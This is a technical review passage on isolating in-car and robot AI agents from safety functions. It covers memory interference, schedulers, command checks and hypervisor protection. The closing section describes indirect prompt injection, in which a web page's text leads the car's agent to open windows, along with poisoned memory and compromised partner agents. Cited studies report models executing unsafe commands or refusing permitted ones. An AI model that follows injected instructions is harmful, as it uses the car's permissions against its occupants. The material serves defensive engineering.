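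These replies address the complaint about stopping tasks permanently. They don't fully answer Esper and colleagues, because the critical task still meets its deadline only if the system restrains the less critical one in time. Mignerey and colleagues found no mode switch for doing this in any of the ten scheduling methods they examined in four hypervisors. A carmaker using one of these would have to add the switch and show that it works, so a timetable or separate cores will usually be easier to justify for an agent.

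### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

The scheduling models assume short jobs that repeat. If the system drops one camera job, another can follow with a fresh image. An agent, however, may spend several seconds on a single request and send several commands while working on it.

Many of the analyses assume that a low-criticality job finishes once it has started, and that the system holds back only later ones. This works for a 3 ms piece of speech output. If engineers treated a whole spoken request as one job, they would have to add seconds of agent work to the response time of every critical task the request can interrupt. They therefore have to divide the request into small jobs, so that the system can stop the agent between any two of them.

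Suppose a driver asks the agent to close the windows and make the car two degrees warmer, and the system stops the agent after it has sent both commands but before it has recorded them. If the agent starts again from the beginning, closing the windows twice does no harm, but the car ends up four degrees warmer. Pausing the agent and resuming it later avoids the repetition, but its information may be out of date. For example, an agent that decided to open the tailgate while the car was parked might send the command after the car has started moving. The ordinary gaps in the timetable are less of a problem, because the agent keeps its place and waits no more than 8 ms.

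*q-AMC*, by Le Boudec, Tran and colleagues, studies a related case at the electronics company Thales, where neural networks that process sensor data run beside critical tasks. These networks can stop early and give a rougher result, but a job produces nothing if the system interrupts it before it completes its chosen version. When such a task exceeds its budget, q-AMC therefore first lowers its quality target, and drops all low-criticality tasks only if that isn't enough. In simulations, this improved the quality of the results by up to 44.6% compared with dropping the tasks immediately. An agent could similarly give a shorter answer or use a smaller model. That wouldn't help with a sequence of commands, since carrying out only half of it may leave the car in a state that nobody asked for.

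### A robot arm with and without isolation

*Jiao* tests isolation on a six-joint industrial robot arm whose controller is meant to send commands to the motors every 1 ms. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the robot company OpenMind ran the controller on a D9340 chip with four Arm Cortex-A55 cores, a separate real-time core and 4 GB of memory. The Jailhouse hypervisor gave each partition its own cores.

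The design has three partitions. One runs Linux with user applications and ROS 2, widely used robot software. Another runs the motor control. The third supervises the other two and can cut power to the motors or apply the brakes, even if the motor control has stopped responding. Users often adjust settings such as force limits after a robot leaves the factory, so a separate service checks each change before the motor control applies it. Messages between partitions carry a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to reveal corrupted, repeated or late data.

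The researchers recorded network traffic to the motors for ten minutes in each setup. In the setup without isolation, the controller ran alongside the robot's usual software, including perception. The researchers then replayed the same workload with the partitions in place. The deviations below are from the median cycle time.

| Measure | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles within 10 µs of 1 ms | 91.8% | 99.7% |
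| Standard deviation | 12.6 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Deviation that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Deviation that 99.9% of cycles stayed within | 101.0 µs | 13.2 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles more than 50 µs off | 2.04% | None |
| Missed cycles (over 2 ms) | None | None |

Isolation made the timing much steadier, and the longest cycle fell from 1.32 to 1.03 ms. Steady timing matters when several joints have to move together. However, the controller didn't miss a cycle in either setup, so the experiment doesn't show that isolation prevented a failure. The measurements also covered only ten minutes, so larger deviations could occur over the years a robot may be in use.

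The partitions separated cores, memory and devices together, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the cores. The researchers tested only one kind of control task and didn't deliberately introduce faults, so the supervising partition and the message checks remain largely untested. They don't mention running a language model, which could compete for memory more heavily than the perception software did.

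### The assumption behind the timetable

The timetable reserves 2 ms for the braking check, on the assumption that the check never needs longer. That assumption is fairly safe on a chip with one core and no accelerators, because nothing else runs during the braking window. On a larger chip, other cores remain busy during that window. If the agent has started a job on an AI accelerator, the accelerator can also keep reading memory after the agent's window closes.

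Mignerey and colleagues exclude competition for caches and memory from their definition of temporal isolation. Le Boudec and colleagues include an allowance for this competition in each budget, but say that it is difficult or even impossible to quantify in practice. In *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, Benz (2026) found that data transfers by accelerators slowed time-critical programs on an automotive chip. The braking check can therefore get its full 2 ms on the core and still not finish, because it spends part of that time waiting for memory.

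## Limiting the slowdown an AI model causes through shared memory

A language model rereads most of its parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. This can make the braking check wait much longer for memory, even when the two run on separate cores.

### Why a model crowds out other work

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose processor cores and graphics processor (GPU) share 128 GB of memory. One of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and moves 15.2 GB of data per token. The memory can deliver at most 273 GB per second, so each token takes at least 15.2 ÷ 273 seconds, or about 56 ms. The measured time was 69 to 74 ms per token, which means the model used 75% to 80% of the maximum bandwidth while writing.

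A robot's time-critical tasks need far less memory bandwidth. Mapping nearby obstacles from laser scans moved about 1.1 GB per run, and estimating distances from two camera images moved 370 MB. These two tasks and a third, each running ten times a second, used 18.7 GB per second on average, or 7% of the maximum. In theory, the memory could serve both the model and the robot.

Tasks on a processor core slow down even when memory bandwidth is unused, because a GPU can have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, while a core has only a few. Zhang and Ma ran a program on one core that could read 30 GB per second when it ran alone. When the AI model ran at the same time, the program read only 6.6 GB per second, although about 50 GB per second of bandwidth went unused. In another test, a continuous stream of GPU requests lengthened the average wait for a single read from 126 to 284 nanoseconds.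 The program found its data in the cache almost as often as before, so cache colouring would not have shortened the wait.

*MemGuard* (Yun, Yao and colleagues, 2013) explains why such waits are also hard to predict. A memory chip has several banks, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. On the memory used in the paper, a read from the open row took 9 cycles and a read from a different row took 19. The memory controller therefore reorders requests to serve those for the open row first. This delivers more data overall, but a single request from a braking check may have to wait while the controller serves a long run of requests from another program.

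Some chips make the imbalance worse by giving the AI accelerator priority access to memory. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in the Shadows*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a OnePlus 13 phone while using 25 popular apps, one at a time. The share of frames that visibly stuttered rose by 153%, while the model slowed by less than 2%. They found that the phone's Snapdragon 8 Elite chip gives its AI accelerator the same top memory priority as the display, because chip designers expected the accelerator to handle camera video. A language model gets that priority even when a slight delay in its answer would be acceptable.

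The SERENO scheduler lets the model give way to the foreground app between small steps of its work, and reduced stuttering by 58.5% on average. A car chip may have different priority settings from a phone chip, so an assessor needs to check the car chip's settings.

A dedicated accelerator for obstacle detection keeps the agent's jobs out of its queue, but the agent can still slow it down through shared memory. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent.xpu*, ran operations on two accelerators of an Intel laptop chip at the same time, and the memory-heavy ones took longer than they did alone. Sensor data also passes through the shared memory. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, warn that models which generate a robot's actions compete with its incoming sensor data, and that the resulting delays can exceed the deadlines of its control loop.

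### The timetable with slower memory

On the DGX Spark, robotic tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model ran alongside them. Zhang and Ma repeated the test on a server whose H200 accelerator has its own memory, and the tasks didn't slow down.

The 20 ms timetable from the previous section shows what such a slowdown could do. Each frame has two 2 ms slots for a braking check, one 6 ms slot for a camera check, and 10 ms for the agent. Suppose engineers measured the checks' durations while the accelerator was idle, and the agent's model now runs on it continuously.

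| Slowdown | Each braking check | Camera check | Safety work per 20 ms frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ms | 6 ms | 10 ms |
| 1.7 times | 3.4 ms | 10.2 ms | 17 ms |
| 2 times | 4 ms | 12 ms | 20 ms |
| 2.5 times | 5 ms | 15 ms | 25 ms |

With a 1.7-times slowdown, the safety work still fits if engineers resize the windows, but the agent's program has only 3 ms left on that core. With a 2.5-times slowdown, the safety work needs 25 ms and no longer fits, even if the agent gets no time on the core. If the windows stay the same at that slowdown, the hypervisor interrupts the braking check after 2 ms, with 3 ms of work left. The check continues in its next two windows and finishes 21 ms after it started, although its result was due after 10 ms.

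This is an illustration rather than a prediction, because the measured tasks and hardware differ from those in a car. A braking check that works on a small amount of data in the cache might hardly slow down, since Zhang and Ma found that a program with no memory traffic kept its full speed. The camera check is more like the tasks they measured.

Stopping the accelerator during the safety windows would avoid the slowdown. The model would then run for at most half of each frame, so a token would take at least 140 ms instead of about 70. But stopping it in time is difficult because software can't recall work it has already submitted to the GPU. An engine that submits a whole token's work at once keeps the memory busy for around 70 ms. Even a single layer of the model, one of the repeated stages that process each token, takes roughly 2 ms, as long as the braking check's whole window.

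### Memory budgets for processor cores

Engineers have long had ways to limit memory traffic from processor cores. Yun and colleagues' MemGuard system gives each core a budget of memory requests per period, and a counter in the core counts them. When the core has used up its budget, the operating system suspends the core's programs until the next period.

The budgets together must not exceed the bandwidth the memory can deliver in the worst case, which may be much less than its peak. Yun and colleagues' test computer had memory with a peak bandwidth of 6.4 GB per second. In the worst case, every request goes to the same bank and needs a different row, so each 64-byte read takes 47.5 nanoseconds. That gives about 1.3 GB per second. They measured 1.2, so less than a fifth of the peak bandwidth can be guaranteed.

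One way to divide 1.2 GB per second of memory bandwidth among four cores is to give 0.9 to the safety function's core and 0.1 to each of the others. With a period of 1 ms, a budget of 0.1 GB per second allows 100,000 bytes, or about 1,560 reads of 64 bytes. A program reading at 1 GB per second uses up this budget in the first tenth of a millisecond and then sits idle until the next period. The safety function's core can make about 14,000 reads in the same period.

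In one of Yun and colleagues' tests, memory-heavy programs on another core reduced a test program's speed by 53%. The test program kept its guaranteed speed when its core had a memory bandwidth budget of 1 GB per second and the other core had a budget of 0.2 GB per second.

A fixed budget wastes whatever its core doesn't use, so MemGuard can predict how much a core will need and lend the rest to others. This made one background program 3.8 times faster. When a prediction is wrong, a core may get less than its guaranteed share in that period. Yun and colleagues put the error rate below 5%. Engineers can turn lending off for individual cores, and should do so for any core that runs a safety function.

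Later work has moved the budgets into the hypervisor and made them finer. Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) set a budget for each virtual machine, whatever operating system it runs. Enforcing the limits reduced the regulated programs' performance by less than 1% with regulation periods of 2 microseconds or longer. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, argue that interference arises within individual banks, so a single budget for the whole memory ignores the chips' ability to serve several banks in parallel. They limit the traffic to each bank instead.

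Results from older chips may not carry over to the ones carmakers now buy. *Predictable Memory Bandwidth Regulation for DynamIQ Arm Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated MemGuard and a similar system, MemPol, on older Arm cores, while newer chips arrange their cores in clusters of several types.

For an agent, the larger problem is that MemGuard's counters don't include the accelerator's requests. Suspending the agent's core also doesn't stop work that the accelerator has already begun. Core budgets are therefore most useful when the model runs on processor cores, and even then a tight budget can make a large model too slow to be useful. Qwen3-8B would need more than two and a half minutes per token at 0.1 GB per second.

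### Limits built into the chip

A chip can limit an accelerator's traffic if its designers built in the controls. Arm's version is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). Each memory request carries a partition number, and caches and memory controllers apply the limits set for that number. According to Arm's *Memory system resource Partitioning And Monitoring (MPAM)*, the way a component divides its capacity varies by type and by individual component. Some components can also measure how much each partition uses.

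*arm64*, a patch that documents MPAM support in Linux, describes a control that caps the memory bandwidth of a group of programs. Suppose a chip with the DGX Spark's 273 GB per second had such a control for its GPU and limited the agent to a quarter of that, or about 68 GB per second. Qwen3-8B would then need at least 223 ms per token, so it would write at most about 4.5 tokens a second. Three quarters of the bandwidth would remain for everything else. Engineers would still have to find the longest time the braking check could wait for a single memory request on that particular chip, because the cap alone doesn't establish it.

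MPAM has only recently become usable. In May 2025, *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* reported that no off-the-shelf platform offered it. The *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_resctrl.c* shows that Linus Torvalds merged the controls into Linux in April 2026. In *Run the MBA test on arm64 MPAM via the NVIDIA SCF PMU*, Cheng then tested them on a server with Nvidia's Vera processors. At bandwidth limits from 10% to 100%, MPAM's bandwidth readings were within 3–4% of a separate counter's.

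Zhang and Ma found that the firmware on Nvidia's DGX Spark doesn't enable MPAM, although the Linux system they used has the driver for it. The firmware doesn't expose any counters in the memory controller either. Xin and colleagues report that MPAM on the Snapdragon 8 Elite covers the processor cores but not the AI processor. An agent could therefore run its model on the AI processor without MPAM's limits, while the foreground software is subject to them. Intel offers a similar technology, RDT, on its server processors, but *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* cites evidence that it isn't always effective for real-time work.

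A datasheet that lists MPAM is weak evidence for a safety case, because the assessor also needs to know whether the firmware enables MPAM and whether MPAM covers the accelerator that runs the model.

### Ripple's budgets in gigabytes

Where the chip offers no such controls, software can still decide when the model's work starts. Zhang and Ma first tried simpler remedies on the DGX Spark. Reducing the model's share of the GPU barely helped, even when they cut it from 48 processing units to the minimum of eight, because a small part of the GPU can still send enough requests to keep the memory busy. Halving the units to 24 shortened the robotic tasks' typical running time by only 9% and reduced the model's speed by 14%. Lowering the GPU's clock from 2.4 to 1.1 GHz shortened the tasks by 7% and halved the model's speed.

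The Ripple scheduler limits how many gigabytes the model, which runs on the GPU, may move while one of the robot's tasks is running. It can do this because engineers can easily calculate how much data each step of the model will move, and they know when the result of each robot task is due. It is hard to predict when the model will finish a step, and engineers usually don't know how much data a robot task will need.

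It first divides the model's work at points where the model can pause without losing anything. For Qwen3-8B, each token consists of 36 layers and a final output step, and each layer moves about 0.39 GB. Ripple then estimates two things for each robotic task from its past running times, namely how long it takes without interference and how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays it. The allowance is:

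allowance = (deadline − time without interference) ÷ delay per gigabyte

Suppose a task has to finish within 60 ms, takes 40 ms when it runs alone and is delayed by 5 ms for every gigabyte the GPU moves. The model may then move (60 − 40) ÷ 5 = 4 GB while the task runs, which is enough for ten layers, or about a quarter of a token. Ripple releases this allowance gradually, so halfway through the 40 ms the model may have moved at most 2 GB. If several tasks are running, the model's next piece of work has to fit within the smallest remaining allowance. Ripple subtracts the data moved by that work from the allowance of every task it overlaps with.

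Ripple uses cautious values for both estimates and updates them after each job. The updates help when conditions change. Zhang and Ma started two more memory-heavy programs partway through a run. During the two disturbances, one robotic task, which searches for nearby points in laser scans, missed 0.6% and 1.0% of its deadlines, compared with 60% and 67% when the updates were switched off.

The main tests combined three robotic tasks with one language model that wrote continuously and a second model that examined an image every five or ten seconds. The target was for each robotic task to miss at most 2% of its deadlines and for the image model to miss none. Zhang and Ma set most of the deadlines 10% to 100% above the time within which a task finished 99% of its jobs while the two AI models were idle. The table gives the results for one of four combinations and reports the robotic task with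 the most misses.

| How the models' work is scheduled | Deadline 10% longer | Deadline 50% longer | Deadline 100% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% missed, 9.55 tokens/s | 99.7% missed, 9.55 tokens/s | 17.3% missed, 9.55 tokens/s |
| Pausing both models while a robotic task runs | 98.9% missed, 8.03 tokens/s | 84.2% missed, 8.03 tokens/s | 1.1% missed, 8.03 tokens/s |
| SERENO, its more protective setting | 85.5% missed, 7.25 tokens/s | 67.0% missed, 7.25 tokens/s | 4.6% missed, 7.25 tokens/s |
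| SiGAMMA, which fills the GPU with a dummy program | 100% missed, 6.16 tokens/s | 21.5% missed, 6.16 tokens/s | 0.02% missed, 6.16 tokens/s |
| Ripple | 0.8% missed, 4.06 tokens/s | 0.8% missed, 7.00 tokens/s | 0.1% missed, 8.44 tokens/s |

Ripple was the only method that met the target at every deadline setting in all four combinations, and its worst rate was 1.05%. The language model kept about 73% of its uncontrolled speed with the middle deadline and about 43% with the tightest. Pausing the model can come too late, because the pause command that Zhang and Ma used takes effect only after the model finishes its current step, which could last around 70 ms for the language model and 285 ms for an image, longer than many of the robotic tasks' deadlines. SERENO's poor results are less informative, because its designers built it for phone apps and it doesn't take deadlines into account.

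In two one-hour runs, the three tasks missed between 0.25% and 0.72% of their deadlines, and the image model missed none. Each task runs 36,000 jobs an hour, so a miss rate of 0.72% still means about 260 late results an hour.

Ripple failed when Zhang and Ma had the GPU bypass it and copy data for three seconds at close to 190 GB per second. The robotic tasks missed 3.2% to 3.7% of their deadlines over the full runs, and the image model missed four of 40. The allowances took up to 24 seconds to recover. When Ripple started without earlier measurements of the tasks, two of them also missed more than 2% of their deadlines during the preparation period, before scoring began.

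The language model's workload was also light compared with an agent's. It repeatedly answered the same 37-token prompt, while an agent may have to read long tool descriptions or a web page. Qwen3-8B reads its parameters about once to process a 37-token prompt, but for a 16,384-token prompt it moves data equal to 18.9 times their size. Zhang and Ma leave dividing long prompts more finely to future work.

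### EdgePace's warning signals

In *EDGEPACE*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this slowdown on a OnePlus 13 phone and three Nvidia Jetson boards for robots and similar machines, the Orin Nano Super, AGX Orin and Thor. On the Orin Nano Super, they processed video from four cameras at 30 frames a second, so each frame had a deadline of about 33 ms. Running a GPU program that mostly calculated alongside this had a negligible effect. A program that constantly moved data through memory made the video processing miss 72.78% of its deadlines, although the slowest 5% of frames took only about 50% longer than before. With a real model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the video processing missed 18.33% of its deadlines.

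Pausing the model when total memory traffic got too high worked badly. An alarm set at 28 GB per second caught only 45.26% of the missed deadlines, and 93.84% of its warnings were false. Bandwidth meters report an average over a period such as 20 ms, which can hide a short burst that delays a frame. High traffic also does no harm when the camera task doesn't need the memory.

Mei and colleagues' scheduler, EdgePace, instead uses counters on the cores that run the protected task. The counters measure how often the task fetches data from outside the cache and what share of its time it spends waiting for memory. Together with the time left until the deadline, these measurements caught 84% of the missed deadlines in the camera test, and 8.7% of the warnings were false.

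Suppose the camera task started on a frame 12 ms ago, usually takes 25 ms, and has 21 ms left before its deadline. It needs another 13 ms, so it has 8 ms to spare. EdgePace combines this margin with the two memory signals into a risk score. At low risk the model carries on, at medium risk EdgePace admits one piece of the model's work at a time, and at high risk it holds the model back and checks again every millisecond. The pieces are smaller than a layer and last 2.3 ms on average on the Orin Nano Super. Work already on the GPU still has to finish, which took no more than about 4 ms in 99% of cases.

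Across all tests, EdgePace reduced missed deadlines by 24.1% to 96.1% and kept 64.9% to 98.5% of the model's throughput. The second kind of test used a simulated robot arm that had to process an image within 40 ms to follow a moving target. Without a language model it missed no deadlines. These are some of the results:

| Device and task | Deadlines missed without EdgePace | Deadlines missed with EdgePace | Model throughput kept |
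|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super, cameras | 18.33% | 7.67% | 71.5% |
| OnePlus 13, cameras | 66.78% | 5.83% | 90.4% |
| Orin Nano Super, robot arm | 10.12% | 4.47% | 79.9% |
| AGX Orin, robot arm, with an image model | 7.53% | 0.29% | 93.4% |
| Thor, robot arm, with an image model | 23.00% | 7.50% | 98.5% |

The improvement is large, but at 30 frames a second, a 7.67% miss rate still means more than two late frames every second. Compressing the model's parameters to four bits each helped about as much on the Orin Nano Super. It reduced missed deadlines to 8.67% without any scheduler and also made the model faster. Adding EdgePace lowered the miss rate further, to 4.24%.

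EdgePace is also designed to deliver the model's answer before the camera images behind it are out of date, which conflicts with protecting a safety function. If waiting longer would make the answer too late, EdgePace lets the model continue even when the risk to the camera task is high. In another four-camera test on the Orin Nano Super, running jobs in order of arrival limited missed deadlines to 3.56% but slowed the model so much that all its answers expired. Mei and colleagues reasonably treat that as a failure, because their cameras and model work together. If the protected task were braking control and the model only chatted with passengers, expired answers would be the better outcome, and a carmaker would have to remove EdgePace's exception for answers about to expire.

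### Fewer late results or a guaranteed limit

Ripple and EdgePace make late results rarer, but a safety case for braking needs a limit on how late a result can be. Ripple's target allows 2% of results to be late over a period of 100 seconds, so a task that runs ten times a second could be late 20 times in that period, possibly all in a row. An obstacle map could then be out of date for two seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres.

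Both schedulers also rely on times their developers measured, and later runs may take longer. Mei and colleagues state that their measured times for pieces of model work "are not worst-case execution-time bounds". EdgePace needs new calibration whenever the device or the protected workload changes. A carmaker that adds a camera through a software update would have to repeat the calibration.

Both systems rely on the software that runs the model to pause it. Ripple adds pause points to that software, and EdgePace changes how it submits work to the GPU. If a fault or an attacker alters the software, the model may no longer pause, and the safety function loses its protection. Freedom from interference requires protection that doesn't depend on the agent's partition working correctly. A hypervisor or chip that enforces a fixed budget comes closer to meeting this requirement, provided the budget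 also covers the accelerator.

Neither team tested its scheduler on a certified vehicle platform. For now, such schedulers suit functions that can tolerate an occasional late result, for example because a simpler system can stop the machine independently. A function that must never be late needs either memory that the model can't use, as on a safety island or a separate computer, or a hardware-enforced limit on the model's memory traffic. If engineers use a limit, they have to show that the function still meets its deadline when the model uses its full allowance.

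## Checking the commands that leave the agent's partition

Even if an agent cannot change the braking check's memory or slow the check down, it can still send any command the carmaker permits. Without any permissions, the agent could only talk, but drivers want it to lower windows, set routes and change settings. The carmaker therefore has to keep a channel open from the agent to the car and check the commands sent through it.

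### From a spoken request to a window motor

Suppose a driver says "open my window halfway" while the air conditioning is running. The car uses Android Automotive, Google's operating system for infotainment systems. The language model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "driver's window, 50% open", and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out.

The first checks concern the request itself. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a checker built for a simulated in-car assistant. The checker rejects a request for the "front" window, because the tool accepts only specific names such as driver or passenger. It also rejects a destination code that no earlier search returned, so the agent can't invent one. The assistant's written policy requires it to get consent before opening a window more than 25%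 with the air conditioning on. The checker therefore searches the conversation for a question and a "yes" before it allows a request to open a window 50%.

The checker also works out what state the car would be in after the request. The policy requires closing any window open more than 20% when the air conditioning comes on. If the agent asks only to switch on the air conditioning while the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the checker sends the request back with the two missing commands, one to close each window.

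An approved request goes to CarService, the part of Android Automotive through which apps reach the car. CarService checks whether the app has permission. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation*, carmakers should give control of the windows only to system apps, which would stop a downloaded music app from sending the same request. But the permission belongs to the app, so once the agent has it, CarService can't tell whether a particular command began with the driver or with a web page.

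CarService passes the request to the vehicle hardware abstraction layer (vehicle HAL), which turns it into a message for the car's network. The vehicle HAL can check that the message is of a permitted type and comes from a legitimate source. It can also limit how many messages an app sends, so a malicious app can't flood the CAN bus. An older set of compatibility rules, the Android Open Source Project's *9.14. Automotive Vehicle System Isolation*, required both the filtering and the flood protection.

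Android often reaches the CAN bus through another processor. Documentation from the Android Open Source Project describes a typical design in which a small microcontroller with its own real-time operating system handles this access. The microcontroller, or a separate gateway, can block every message that isn't on an allow-list. The list for an infotainment system might include window positions and cabin temperature but no steering commands. A gateway that receives the car's speed can also allow some messages only at certain speeds. The list is useful only if the infotainment system can't change it, and in the Jeep the infotainment system could reprogram the chip between it and the buses.

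The message finally reaches the control unit in the door, which runs the motor. This unit can require a cryptographic signature that proves who sent the message, which ordinary CAN messages lack. It is also the best place for a last check of the vehicle's speed, because the car may have started moving since the agent made its request. Bouchekir and colleagues' assistant took 19.2 seconds per turn with the checker running, long enough for a parked car to reach motorway speed.

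### Two commands, parked and at 100 km/h

Suppose the carmaker lets the agent lower windows and turn off lane keeping. It limits windows to half open above 80 km/h, forbids the agent from changing lane keeping while the car is moving, and allows at most two commands per second. The air conditioning is on, and the driver asks the agent to lower the windows and turn off lane keeping.

| Check | Window to 50%, parked | Window to 50%, 100 km/h | Lane keeping off, parked | Lane keeping off, 100 km/h |
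|---|---|---|---|---|
| App permission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Value range | Pass (0 to 100 allowed) | Pass | Pass (on or off allowed) | Pass |
| Rate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sender's signature | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vehicle speed | Pass | Pass (exactly at the limit) | Pass | Fail |
| Driver confirmation | Required | Required | Required | Not requested |
| Outcome | Opens after a "yes" | Opens after a "yes" | Switches off after a "yes" | The driver has to use the car's own control |

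Only the speed check distinguishes the dangerous request from the other three. A gateway that checked which app sent each message but not the car's speed would let all four through.

Turning off lane keeping while the car is parked can make a later drive less safe. If lane keeping stays off until someone turns it back on, a command that passed the speed check in a car park can leave it off on the motorway an hour later. The carmaker could turn lane keeping on again at the start of each drive, or show the driver that it is off. This is much less of a problem with windows, since a driver will notice an open one.

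### Leaving the decision to the model

A carmaker might want to replace some of these checks with the language model's own judgment of each request. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models judge requests, using 202 scenarios they wrote. Each scenario included a command, the speaker's role, whether the car had authenticated the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available tools. The model had to choose one of seven responses: execute the command, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's own controls, respond to an emergency, or make no tool call because no suitable tool exists. For "Turn off lane assist" at highway speed, the correct response was to leave it to the driver's own controls.

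The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 180 scenarios, or 89.1%. It and the two other cloud models, GPT-4o and a Gemini Flash model, each executed two or three of the 161 commands they should not have executed. They did worse on the 20 commands they should have left to the driver's own controls, each getting between 13 and 17 right.

Small models that could run in a car did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly executed 22 of the 161 commands. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrongly executed only six, but it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. When Afroze and colleagues replaced their detailed rules with general advice about vehicle safety, the 3B model made no dangerous mistakes but refused all 41 of those commands.

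Newer models would probably score higher. The error rates also don't predict accidents, because the scenarios concentrate on difficult cases and Afroze and colleagues assigned the correct answers themselves. They also assumed perfect speech recognition, which makes the task easier than it would be in a car. They want separate software to verify permissions and the vehicle's state before any command takes effect. That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact error rates, because millions of drivers would give such an assistant commands every day and even rare errors would recur.

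Ordinary code can enforce many of these rules. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes an agent for CAR-bench, a simulated in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. The agent's tools enforce fixed policies in their code, so the model doesn't have to remember them. Bouchekir and colleagues tested their system on the same benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tasks with three attempts each. It solved 80% of tasks at least once, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline, but the share solved on all three attempts rose only from 50% to 53.3%, or one extra task. It also used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took six times as long per turn.

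Their checker's design suits a benchmark better than a safety case. If one of its checks crashes, the system ignores that check so that a fault can't block a good request. If a draft still has errors after the permitted number of revisions, the model revises it once more, and the system releases the result without checking it again. These choices help the system complete tasks, but if a check that protects people crashes, the system should block the command, at least where leaving the car as it is would be safe.

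### Harness and an untrusted Android

The checks in the agent's program, in CarService and in the vehicle HAL all run inside Android, so an attacker who controls Android can skip them and send messages to the network directly. *Harness* (Gong, Hong and colleagues at Zhejiang University, 2025) lists 13 ways to subvert the path from the touchscreen to the control units, any one of which is enough to take over vehicle functions. It also presents a system designed to protect this path even when the attacker fully controls Android's kernel.

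Harness uses the hypervisor to protect a small group of programs: the carmaker's vehicle-control apps, CarService, the vehicle HAL and the component that assembles the screen image. Each runs in its own enclave, an area of memory that Android's kernel can't read or change. The kernel still schedules these programs and handles their files, but the hypervisor inspects the operations that could be used against them. When one protected program calls another, the hypervisor transfers the data and rejects calls from outside the group.

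Only the vehicle HAL can reach the car's network. It signs each message with a key it shares with the control unit, and adds a counter so that an attacker can't record a message and send it again. Malware that wrote a door-unlocking message straight to the bus would fail because the door's control unit would find no valid signature.

The attacker could instead fake a tap on the "unlock" button. To prevent this, the hypervisor records each real touch on the part of the screen where a protected app shows its controls. When the app receives a touch, it queries the hypervisor for a record with the same position and action, and ignores the touch if there is none.

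Gong and colleagues built a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using Google's virtual Android device and the KVM hypervisor. Harness detected all the attacks they simulated. They also reviewed 26 known flaws in infotainment systems and argued that exploiting them would still not give an attacker control of the vehicle.

The overhead was modest. Scores on a general benchmark fell by 3.35% on one core and 6.09% on several, and memory use rose by less than 4%. An empty app took 1.41 seconds to start instead of 1.23. Calls to vehicle functions took 22% longer on average, but the prototype only emulated those functions. In a real car, each call would also include network transmission time, so the relative increase would be smaller.

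Gong and colleagues make the strong assumption that the hypervisor and the protected apps have no exploitable flaws, although attackers broke out of a virtual machine into its host in the ID.4. Harness also requires control units that support encrypted messages. It doesn't prevent an attacker from blocking commands altogether, and the team didn't test it in a car.

For an agent, the most important limit is that Harness excludes attacks on voice assistants. Harness relies on a touch on the screen as evidence that the driver wants something, and a spoken request doesn't provide that evidence. An agent outside the protected group can't call the critical vehicle functions, but one inside it could call all of them, because Harness doesn't yet give each program separate permissions. An assistant that needs to control only the windows could therefore also control the door locks. Gong and colleagues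 say they could add finer rules. These would limit which functions the agent could call but still wouldn't show whether the driver wanted a particular command.

### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

A language model receives the carmaker's instructions, the driver's words and the results of its searches as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Skill-Inject* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the user writes text meant to override the system's rules. In indirect injection, someone else places such text in a web page, email or tool result that the agent reads during an ordinary task. The security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the threats to applications built on language models.

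Suppose a driver asks when a restaurant closes, and the restaurant's web page contains text that the agent takes for an order to open the windows. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own permission to control the car to carry out an instruction from a source that has no such permission. The resulting command comes from the right app, has a valid value and carries the right signature. No partition fails, because the text arrived through a connection that the agent needs for its work.

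Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, analyse this threat for cars in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*. They warn that an assistant with long-term memory may store a planted instruction and follow it on a later trip. Assistants also increasingly exchange messages with other companies' agents, for example to book a table. Google's protocol for this authenticates the sender but leaves the receiving agent to judge the content. If an attacker has taken over the booking agent, its messages still carry valid credentials, and the car's agent may give them the same weight as the driver's words.

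There is little published evidence from cars. Stappen and colleagues illustrate their analysis with real flaws in an office assistant and a programming tool, but their car scenarios are hypothetical. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, quotes a study that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against assistants that run on Google's Gemini, using items such as emails and calendar invitations. General Motors uses Gemini in its cars, but the study covered the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions. A car's version may have different tools and protections.

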